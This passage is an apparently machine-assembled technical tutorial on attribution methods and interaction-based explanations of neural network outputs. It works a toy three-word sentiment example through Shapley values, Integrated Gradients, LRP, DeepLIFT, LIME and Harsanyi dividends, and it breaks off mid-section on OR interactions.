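# Attribution Methods and Interaction-Based Explanations of Neural Network Outputs

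## What does each kind of explanation say about one prediction?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training sets these values so that the function turns inputs into useful outputs, and they then stay fixed. Anyone with access to the network can compute its output for any input, but reading the values (billions of them in a large language model) does not reveal why the network classified a film review as positive or a loan application as risky.

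People sometimes need such a reason, and occasionally the law requires one. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an applicant must send a notice with the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal for picking those reasons with an explanation algorithm. The usual tool for this is an attribution method, which gives each part of the input one score for its contribution to the output. An interaction-based explanation also scores groups of parts, because parts that appear together can change the output by more or less than they do separately.

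Both kinds of explanation are post hoc, meaning they are computed after training without changing the network. Both are also local, meaning they explain one output for one input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reserves "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

Attribution scores describe the network, not the world. A loan applicant can't use a high score for income to predict the effect of a raise, since a raise would probably also change their savings and debts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution scores can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state those assumptions.

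### From a network to a table of outputs

Most networks produce many numbers. A classifier produces one per class, and a language model produces one for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. An explanation covers a single number, so someone has to choose which. For a classifier, a common choice is the logit of the predicted class, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give language models multiple-choice questions and track log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer token. This quantity is 0 when p is one half and has no upper or lower limit.

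For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) first records the passage that the model wrote for the full prompt, then removes parts of the prompt and measures how probable that same passage remains. The target must also stay fixed for a classifier. If the classifier labeled the full review "positive", every later measurement uses the score for "positive", even on altered reviews that it would label "negative".

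The person explaining a prediction also chooses the input variables, which are the units that can receive a score, and decides how large they are. Kang and colleagues use words for film reviews but whole sentences for a question-answering task over Wikipedia articles. Qin and colleagues prefer words to tokens because models split words differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" in two, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. They also keep the prompt template (labels such as "Answer:") fixed, so only the question and its options can receive a score. Any text not chosen as a variable gets no score, no matter how much it affects the output.

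To measure how the output depends on a word, practitioners mask the word and see how the output changes. Masking replaces an input variable with a baseline value that is treated as absence, because a network generally cannot accept an input with a missing variable. For text, the baseline is often a special mask token. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses such a token for words and zeros for image patches, while *Technical Report* (2025) uses each variable's average value across input samples. A baseline can also be a distribution, in which case practitioners draw many replacement values from the data, run the network on each, and average the outputs.

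None of these baselines represents a truly missing input, since even a patch of zeros has a colour, and changing the baseline can change the explanation. Covert and colleagues define a method by how it removes variables, which model behaviour it studies, and how it summarises the results. They use just these three choices to describe 26 existing methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME.

Once the output, the variables and the baseline are chosen, the network can be treated as a set function v, a rule that assigns a number to every subset of the variables. For any subset S of the full set of variables N, v(S) is the network's output when the variables in S keep their values and the baseline replaces all the others. Then v(N) is the output for the full input, and v(∅) is the output when only baseline values remain. Three variables have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024, and twenty have over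 a million, which is why *Revisiting Generalization Power* picks only ten words or ten patches per input.

### Three words and eight outputs

Kang and colleagues open with a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". The line is praise, but it contains "never" and "fails", which on their own suggest a complaint. The same three words appear in Deng's talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, and they make a convenient small example.

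Suppose that "never", "fails" and "impress" are the only three input variables, and write a, b and c for them, each equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when a mask replaces it. Suppose also that the sentiment score is

f = −a − b + 2c + 3ab − 3ac − 3bc + 5abc.

These numbers are invented rather than taken from a network, which lets us answer every question about f exactly by arithmetic. Positive scores favour "positive review". If we read the scores as log-odds, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and a score of −2 to about 12%.

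| Words that stay | a, b, c | Output v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| never | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| fails | 0, 1, 0 | −1 |
| impress | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| never, impress | 1, 0, 1 | −2 |
| fails, impress | 0, 1, 1 | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

The pattern is roughly what an English speaker would expect. "Impress" scores as positive, "never impress" and "fails to impress" score as negative, and "never fails to impress" scores exactly as high as "impress" alone.

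### Scores for words, effects for groups

The best-known attribution score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average change in output from unmasking a word, taken over every order in which the words could be unmasked. In the example, "never", "fails" and "impress" each score 2/3. The scores add up to 2, which is the output for the full phrase minus the output with every word masked. Most attribution methods are designed to have this property, called completeness.

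By this measure, all three words pushed the review equally towards "positive". Kang and colleagues report the same kind of result for the original sentence, where methods that score single words gave "never" and "fails" positive scores. The calculation is correct, but a network in which each word added 2/3 and combinations had no effect would receive the same three scores. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two networks they have, and would have no reason to suspect that "never impress" comes out at −2.

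An interaction-based explanation reports the effect of each combination of inputs separately. An interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for. "Never" alone gives −1 and "fails" alone gives −1, so the pair would give −2 if the two words worked separately. The pair actually gives 1, which is 3 higher, so its interaction is 3. Qin and colleagues give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning depends on both words.

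*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses that "interaction" refers to how variables behave inside the model, regardless of how they correlate in the data. Whether two words interact therefore doesn't depend on how often they occur together. In the paper's example, f = 3x₁x₂, the variables interact because the output's sensitivity to x₁ depends on the value of x₂.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, and by convention a single word's own effect counts as order one. The full list for the example is:

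- order one: "never" −1, "fails" −1, "impress" +2
- order two: "never" with "fails" +3, "never" with "impress" −3, "fails" with "impress" −3
- order three: all three words +5

These are the coefficients of f. For a real network, nobody knows the coefficients in advance, but a formula that adds and subtracts entries of the table recovers them. The output for any masked version of the phrase is the sum of the effects of every group whose words all remain. For "never impress" that is −1 + 2 − 3 = −2, as in the table.

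The list shows that combining either negative word with "impress" lowers the score, and combining the two negative words raises it. The +5 is the effect of the three-word combination, not the score of the whole phrase. It is the difference between the actual output, 2, and the sum of the single-word and pair effects, −3.

The same contrast appears in tabular data. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, from the documentation for the shapiq software package, examines a model of Californian house prices that predicts $454,000 for a house near San Francisco. Shapley values give longitude and latitude positive scores. When the explanation can also score pairs of features, latitude no longer has an individual contribution and its effect appears as an interaction with longitude. That makes sense because latitude alone doesn't identify San Francisco.

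An interaction-based explanation can take much longer to read than an attribution. For a three-word input it lists seven numbers, while attribution lists three, and for a ten-word input it lists 1,023. A list that long is useful as an explanation only if nearly all of its entries are close to zero, and experiments on trained networks have to establish whether they are.

### How to check an explanation against the network

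Faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts the network's outputs on masked inputs. To measure it, turn the explanation into a predictor. For attribution scores, start from v(∅) and add the scores of the variables that stay. For interactions, start from the same place and add the effects of the groups that stay whole. Writing v̂(S) for the prediction and v̄ for the average output over all masks, Kang and colleagues use

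R² = 1 − Σ(v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ(v(S) − v̄)².

An R² of 1 means the explanation predicts perfectly. An R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative R² means it does worse. When there are few variables, the sums in R² run over every subset of them. Long inputs have too many subsets for this, so Kang and colleagues compute R² on 10,000 random masks for each input.

In the example, the Shapley scores predict 4/3 for "never impress", where the true output is −2. Their squared errors over all eight rows add up to about 29.7, against 18.9 for the constant guess, so R² is about −0.57. The seven interactions have a perfect R² of 1. However, together with v(∅) they make eight free numbers, which can reproduce any eight outputs, so a high R² is more informative when the list is short.

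The example is deliberately extreme, with interactions larger than the words' separate effects. In a network where the words' effects mostly add up, a single score per word would predict the output well.

R² over random masks is only one way to define faithfulness, and the definitions conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three other measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change when the input is perturbed. Sufficiency measures how little the output falls after keeping only a selected set of words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls after deleting those words.

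Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree on the three-word phrase if one explanation selects "impress" and another selects "never". Keeping only "impress" leaves the output at 2, while keeping only "never" gives −1, so "impress" scores higher on sufficiency. Deleting "impress" lowers the output only to 1, while deleting "never" lowers it to −2, so "never" scores higher on comprehensiveness. Random masks have their own bias because they hide about half of the words on average, so they test the explanation mostly on sentences that nobody would write.

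### What a reader may want to know

People who ask which words mattered usually want a ranking, perhaps because they have to list four reasons on a form. Attribution scores provide a ranking, but it depends on the baseline and the rule for dividing credit. For the review, the scores produce a three-way tie.

The table also shows how much the output changes when one word is removed, which is a different quantity from the word's Shapley value. Removing either "never" or "fails" lowers the output by 4, while removing "impress" lowers it by only 1, even though the three words have the same Shapley value. Measuring these drops takes one extra run of the network per word and requires no explanation method.

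Kang and colleagues found a version of this problem in a real model. They gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull it, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Yet *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Kang and colleagues' own method found a strong interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" along with "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero.

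This result is suggestive, but it comes from one prompt, and replacing four words changes more of the text than replacing two. Butler and colleagues describe no comparison in which they replaced four other words. The test also doesn't match what SHAP estimates, which is the effect of removing a word, because a synonym keeps most of the word's meaning.

Neither kind of explanation can identify the rule the network used to get its answer. Two networks could both produce the eight outputs in the table, one because it has learned how negation works in English and the other because it has memorised eight strings. Their Shapley values and interactions would be identical, because both kinds of explanation depend only on v. Sarpong and Commey list a closely related property, that networks computing the same function receive the same scores, among the axioms that researchers use to characterise attribution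 methods. This is a sensible requirement, but it also means that the scores can't show which of the two networks has learned negation.

Researchers disagree about how much interactions reveal about a network's internal computation. Deng calls each one an elementary inference pattern of the network. Qin and colleagues argue that interactions constitute a model's internal logic, partly because their sum matches the output on every masked input. That match can't support the claim by itself, since it holds for any table of eight numbers, even an invented one. Their experiments provide better evidence, because a small share of the interactions nearly reproduces the outputs, but this evidence still concerns only outputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) claim more modestly that identifying which combinations of inputs matter is a precursor to asking how the model computes with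 them. Answering that second question requires examining the network's internals and intervening on its parts.

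## How does an attribution method give each input variable a score?

The Shapley value is one of dozens of rules researchers have proposed for scoring input variables. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) sort them by how they compute the scores. Some methods use the slope of the output, some pass the output value backwards through the layers, and some mask parts of the input and record how the output changes. For the phrase "never fails to impress", correct calculations give "never" a score of 4, 2/3 or 1/4 depending on the method, because the methods measure different things.

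### Slopes at the input

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input variable. The slope for variable i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other variables stay fixed. The earliest gradient-based attributions, saliency maps, use this slope or its absolute value as the score. One forward pass (computing the output) and one backward pass (computing the slopes) give the scores for all the variables, however many there are.

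For the three-word phrase, the slopes follow from the formula for f:

- never: ∂f/∂a = −1 + 3b − 3c + 5bc
- fails: ∂f/∂b = −1 + 3a − 3c + 5ac
- impress: ∂f/∂c = 2 − 3a − 3b + 5ab

The gradient is (4, 4, 1) when all three words are present and (−1, −1, 2) when all three are masked, so the entries for "never" and "fails" change sign. A gradient describes the network at one point, so using it to predict the output elsewhere can give badly wrong results.

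Slopes also depend on inputs that are missing from the table of eight outputs, such as a = 0.9, where "never" is nine-tenths present. A network can take such an input because language models turn each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and those numbers can change gradually from the baseline to the word. The table doesn't determine the outputs in between. If c² replaced c in the formula, all eight outputs would stay the same, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and so would the Shapley values, but the slope for "impress" at the full input would double to 2.

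An embedding can have thousands of entries, each with its own slope, so practitioners need a way to combine the slopes. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by its slope and adds up the products for each token. These products are the exact contributions in a linear network, but in any other network they are estimates that assume the slope stays the same as the entry shrinks to zero. Every variable in the phrase equals 1, so the scores are again (4, 4, 1). They add up to 9, although the output is 2.

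### Saturation, and two ways of averaging slopes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable network to show how a slope can miss an effect entirely:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Many networks apply ReLU at every unit, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network with a single input x can have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises by 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only variable. But the output is saturated at x = 2, meaning that its slope there is 0, so both gradient and gradient × input give x a score of 0.

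SmoothGrad averages the slopes at many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ = average over ε of |∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ε|,

where ε is random Gaussian noise. Its main use is to clean up speckled heatmaps for images. It helps only a little with saturation. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the noise pushes x from 2 to below 1 about 16% of the time, so the score is 0.16. For the phrase, averaging the slopes with their signs, under independent noise, still gives (4, 4, 1). Taking absolute values gives larger numbers and hides whether a word raises or lowers the output.

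Grad-CAM is for image networks, where a late layer holds several grids of numbers called feature maps. For each map Aᵏ, it averages the slope of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ, and then combines the maps:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result is a coarse picture of where the maps that favour the class are active. The three-word formula has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM can't score it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes a similar method for language models. At each generated token, the method uses slopes to weight the channels of an attention layer (where the model combines information from different tokens), then adds up each input token's weighted contribution. It also sets negative totals to zero, so it can't show that a word counted against the output.

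### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the saturation problem by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients multiplies that average by the distance the variable travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the saturated network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full increase in the network's output.

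For the phrase, the three words fade in together, so a = b = c = α. The slope for both "never" and "fails" is then −1 + 5α², which averages −1 + 5/3 = 2/3. The slope for "impress" is 2 − 6α + 5α², which averages 2 − 3 + 5/3 = 2/3. Each word therefore scores 2/3, and the scores add up to 2.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all variables, of the output's slope with respect to that variable times the variable's change from x′ to x. Integrating this rate along the line gives the output's total change, f(x) − f(x′).

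In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, and with it the phrase's scores add up to 2.23 with 20 steps and 2.09 with 50. Huang and Chan use 16 steps on language models to save memory. On the phrase, 16 steps give 2.29 with the gradient taken at the end of each step but 1.995 with it taken at the midpoint, so the position of the points can matter as much as their number.

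Other paths also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. If "never" fades in first, then "fails", then "impress", their scores are −1, 2 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable variables equal scores. Economists already had the same formula, the Aumann–Shapley rule, for dividing the cost of a shared project.

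The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a review containing only "impress" instead of one with every word masked, the output is 2 for both the baseline and the original review, and all three words get a score of 0. The variants Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP address this by averaging over many baselines. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define Integrated Gradients in this general form and prove that it can do no better than guessing at how a network responds to changes in a variable.

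### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT work on a network's individual units, so a formula for the output isn't enough to compute them. Here is one small network that reproduces all eight outputs for the phrase:

f = −a − b + 2c + 3·ReLU(a + b − 1) − 3·ReLU(a + c − 1) − 3·ReLU(b + c − 1) + 5·ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

Each ReLU unit equals 1 when all of its words are present and 0 otherwise. The constants −1 and −2 are biases, which a network adds regardless of the input.

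LRP starts with the output value, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units that produced it in proportion to what each contributed. Those units divide their relevance in the same way until it reaches the input. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where xᵢwᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. Practical versions add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero.

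For the full phrase, the unit for "never" and "fails" contributed 3 to the output, so its relevance is 3. Its input was 1 from each word and −1 from the bias. If the bias takes a proportional share, "never" and "fails" each get 3 and the bias gets −3. Doing this at every unit gives the words scores of (4, 4, 1) and the biases a total of −7. If only the words can receive relevance, "never" and "fails" each get 1.5 from this unit, and the final scores are (2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

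In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the bias absorbs its share of the relevance, while Sarpong and Commey write the rule so that it divides relevance among the inputs alone. LRP is usually described as conserving relevance from layer to layer, but when the bias absorbs a share, the word scores don't add up to the output. Those scores do equal gradient × input here, a match that Sarpong and Commey report for ReLU networks without biases.

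DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value on the baseline input. Its basic "Rescale" rule replaces the slope used in the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated network, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Since x changes by 2, its score is 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients. LRP with a bias share gives x a score of 0, because the ReLU outputs 0 and all the relevance goes to the bias. For the phrase, the ratio is 1/2 at each pair unit and 1/3 at the three-word unit, and each word scores 2/3.

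DeepLIFT doesn't always match Integrated Gradients, and it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have equal outputs for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as unaffected by such rewiring, but this example rules that out. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also counts DeepLIFT and LRP among the methods that lack the property.

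The original LRP rules assume that units add up their inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply computed quantities together and rescale them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that both steps need new rules. An attention layer multiplies an attention weight by a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2, and proportional sharing cannot divide that 2 between its factors. Some methods treat the attention weight as fixed and send all the relevance to the value. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP that many later papers use, divides the relevance between both factors and then continues back through the calculation of the attention weight.

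### Removing one variable at a time

Masking methods need only the network's outputs. The simplest, occlusion, removes one variable and records the drop:

occlusionᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

For the phrase, occlusion gives (4, 4, 1), the same drops found earlier from the table. These scores match gradient × input only because f is linear in each word separately. If c² replaced c, the gradient for "impress" would be 2, but its occlusion score would still be 1. Occlusion also gives a correct score for the saturated network, because changing the input from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.

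The scores add up to 9 because removing any one of the three words breaks the combination, so each word gets full credit for it. Deng and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical study-room detector, in which occlusion gives a book full credit for an effect it shares with a desk and a lamp. Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If a review contains both "great" and "excellent" and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both can score 0.

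Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to generated text without choosing a mask token. Their score for a prompt token is

log [P(response given the full prompt) / P(response given the prompt with that token unknown)].

If the response has probability 0.2 with the token and 0.05 when the token is unknown, the score is log(0.2/0.05) = log 4, or about 1.39. The denominator is the response's average probability over every vocabulary token that could fill the gap, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability given the text on both sides. Models normally predict only from the text on the left, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate these weights. This avoids an arbitrary mask but requires a sum with one term for every entry in the vocabulary.

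### Fitting a straight line to masked outputs

LIME masks many random combinations of variables and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. It chooses scores φ to minimise

Σ π(z)·(v(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)² + penalty.

Here z is a mask, with zᵢ = 1 if variable i stays. The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave the input closer to the original, and the penalty favours explanations with few variables.

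The phrase has only eight masks, so we can use all of them. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit gives each word a score of 1/4, with a constant of −1/2. Each word's score is the average output with the word present minus the average output with it absent. The fit is very poor, with an R² of 0.02. No other choice of one score per word gives a higher R², so the poor fit is due to the linear form.

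LIME's scores depend on how the masks are weighted. If each removed word halves a mask's weight, the scores are about (1.22, 1.22, 0.22). If almost all the weight is on the full phrase and the three versions with one word missing, the scores approach (4, 4, 1), the same as occlusion. The weighting sets the size of the neighbourhood that the scores describe, so reporting LIME scores without it leaves that size unstated.

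### Averaging over every order

The formula for the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where d is the number of variables and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For three words, the weights are 1/3 when no other word is present, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 when both others are present.

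Each row below shows one order for unmasking the words, from left to right, and how much the output changes at each step.

| Order of unmasking | never | fails | impress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never, fails, impress | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| never, impress, fails | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| fails, never, impress | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| fails, impress, never | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| impress, never, fails | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| impress, fails, never | 4 | −4 | 2 |
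| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The effect of "never" ranges from −4 when it follows "impress" alone to +4 when it completes the phrase. Its average effect, 2/3, doesn't occur in any actual context.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** completeness, under its game-theory name.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
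- **Dummy:** a variable that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if one set function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof starts with a function that equals 1 when every variable in a given group is present and 0 otherwise. Variables outside the group get 0 by the dummy property, and those inside must split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every set function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity then determines the scores for all of them.

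Integrated Gradients also splits each product term in f equally, so it gives the same scores for the phrase. But the two methods can differ, as they do for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line, while the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. The methods also differ on the c² version of the phrase, where the Integrated Gradients scores change to (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) and the Shapley values stay at 2/3.

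An exact Shapley calculation needs all 2ᵈ outputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 variables. The usual alternative is to sample random orders. For the phrase, sampling a hundred orders would estimate the score for "never" with a standard error of about 0.29. The scores from each sampled order add up to exactly 2, so the total is correct even when the individual scores are inaccurate. For Integrated Gradients, the total does help check whether enough steps were used.

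KernelSHAP estimates the same values with a regression like LIME's. It gives a mask that keeps k of the d variables the weight

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. With every mask included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. For three words, the other six masks all have weight 1/3, and the answer is again 2/3 for each word.

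Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over how to fill in the masked variables. One approach draws replacement values without regard to the variables that stay. The other, which Shilpika and colleagues use, draws values that fit those variables. The two approaches agree only when the variables are independent. The first can feed the network inputs that never occur in real data. The second can give credit to a variable that the network ignores because it helps predict one that the network uses.

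### What the scores cost, and which methods people use on language models

In the table below, d is the number of input variables, and N, K and M are numbers that the user chooses.

| Method | What the score measures | Scores for the phrase | Passes through the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Slope at the input | 4, 4, 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | Slope times the variable's value | 4, 4, 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
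| SmoothGrad, with signs | Average slope near the input | 4, 4, 1 | N forward, N backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope from baseline to input, times distance | 2/3 each | K forward, K backward |
| LRP | Share of the output passed back through the layers | 4, 4, 1 or 2/3 each | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | Share of the change from the baseline | 2/3 each | 2 forward, 1 backward |
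| Occlusion | Effect of one removal | 4, 4, 1 | d + 1 forward |
| LIME, equal weights | Coefficient in the best linear fit | 1/4 each | M forward |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding the variable, over all orders | 2/3 each | 2ᵈ forward, or about M × d for M sampled orders |

For a 500-word prompt, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Occlusion takes 501 forward passes, and estimating Shapley values from 100 sampled word orders takes about 50,000. These figures are for explaining a single output number, such as the probability of the whole recorded answer. Explaining each token of a long answer separately multiplies the work.

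Backward passes require access to the model's weights, so researchers mostly run the gradient methods on open models. Huang and Chan compare plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and find that none is clearly best on their sufficiency measure. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the first three as comparison methods on the same Llama model. Both papers also include attention weights, which require only a forward pass. Attention weights are a poor substitute for attribution because quite different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction.

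LRP has become more practical for large models because it needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it as the input times a modified gradient, changing the slope rules only at certain layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores during text generation, where thousands of masked runs per token would be infeasible. LRP's rules are still changing, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions for transformers left out the relevance that belongs to a token's position in the text.

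Shapley values are still common in research on language models, but the computation they require limits how much text people can explain. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP is computationally demanding on long inputs. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that an earlier SHAP-based comparison of models' answers and explanations covered only about 100 samples. The paper used LIME instead, which lost some precision but allowed a comparison of tens of thousands of samples.

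*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text. The four properties hold once someone chooses a number to explain, such as the probability of a recorded answer. But a model could have given the same answer in many other words, and a prompt word that makes one phrasing more likely may not affect the answer's meaning.

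## How is the interaction among a group of variables measured?

For two input variables i and j, the interaction is the change from unmasking both, minus the changes from unmasking each one alone:

[v(ij) − v(∅)] − [v(i) − v(∅)] − [v(j) − v(∅)] = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅).

For "never" and "fails", this gives the 3 found earlier, which is also how much "fails" changes the effect of "never". Adding "never" lowers the output by 1 when "fails" is masked and raises it by 2 when "fails" is present, a difference of 2 − (−1) = 3.

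That calculation keeps "impress" masked throughout. If "impress" stays in all four inputs, the same difference is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 2 = 8. Both values are correct, but they treat the third word differently. When an input has three or more variables, anyone measuring the interaction between two of them has to decide what to do with the rest, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from this choice.

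### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend masks everything outside the group. For the three-word group, it takes the interaction of "never" and "fails" with "impress" present, which is 8, and subtracts their interaction with "impress" masked, which is 3. The remaining 5 is the part that needs all three words. Repeating this step for larger groups gives the general formula

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every T ⊆ S,

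where |S| is the number of variables in S. The group's own output has a plus sign, groups with one variable fewer have a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating down to the empty set. For the phrase, the eight outputs give:

| Group S | Outputs added and subtracted | I(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| fails | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| impress | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 | 3 |
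| never, impress | −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 | −3 |
| fails, impress | −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 | −3 |
| all three | 2 − 1 − (−2) − (−2) + (−1) + (−1) + 2 − 0 | 5 |

The last seven rows are the coefficients of f. For this to work in general, the dividends inside any kept set T must add up to v(T). To prove it, substitute the formula for I(S) and collect the terms that contain the same output v(L):

Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} v(L) × [Σ_{L ⊆ S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|S| − |L|)].

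Suppose T has m variables that L lacks. Each S in the bracket consists of L plus k of those m variables, and there are C(m, k) ways to choose them. The bracket therefore equals Σ C(m, k)(−1)^k = (1 − 1)^m, which is 0 whenever m is at least 1. Only the L = T term remains, and its bracket is 1, so the sum is v(T).

No other list of effects has this property. The identity requires I(∅) = v(∅) for the empty set and I(i) = v(i) − v(∅) for a single variable. Each larger group then adds one equation with one new unknown, so its effect is also uniquely determined. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) defines an explanation as faithful if it satisfies the identity on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n variables.

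Computing the dividend of a group of k variables requires 2ᵏ outputs. The dividend is also sensitive to errors in these outputs, which matters when each output is an estimate, such as an average over sampled baseline values. If the errors are independent and typically the same size, the typical error of the dividend is √(2ᵏ) times that of a single output, or 32 times for ten variables.

Dividends also depend on which parts of the input count as variables. If "impress" were part of a fixed template instead of a variable, the dividend of "never" and "fails" would be 8.

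### OR interactions

A dividend is sometimes called an AND interaction because its effect appears only when every variable in the group is present. Many words don't combine this way. In Li and Zhang's example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

Suppose the score drops by 1 if at least one of the two adjectives is present. The dividends are then −1 for "boring", −1 for "disappointing" and +1 for the pair. The +1 corrects for counting the drop twice, and doesn't mean that the combination sounds like praise.

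An OR interaction treats this as one effect, present whenever at least one member of the group is present. The OR effects must satisfy

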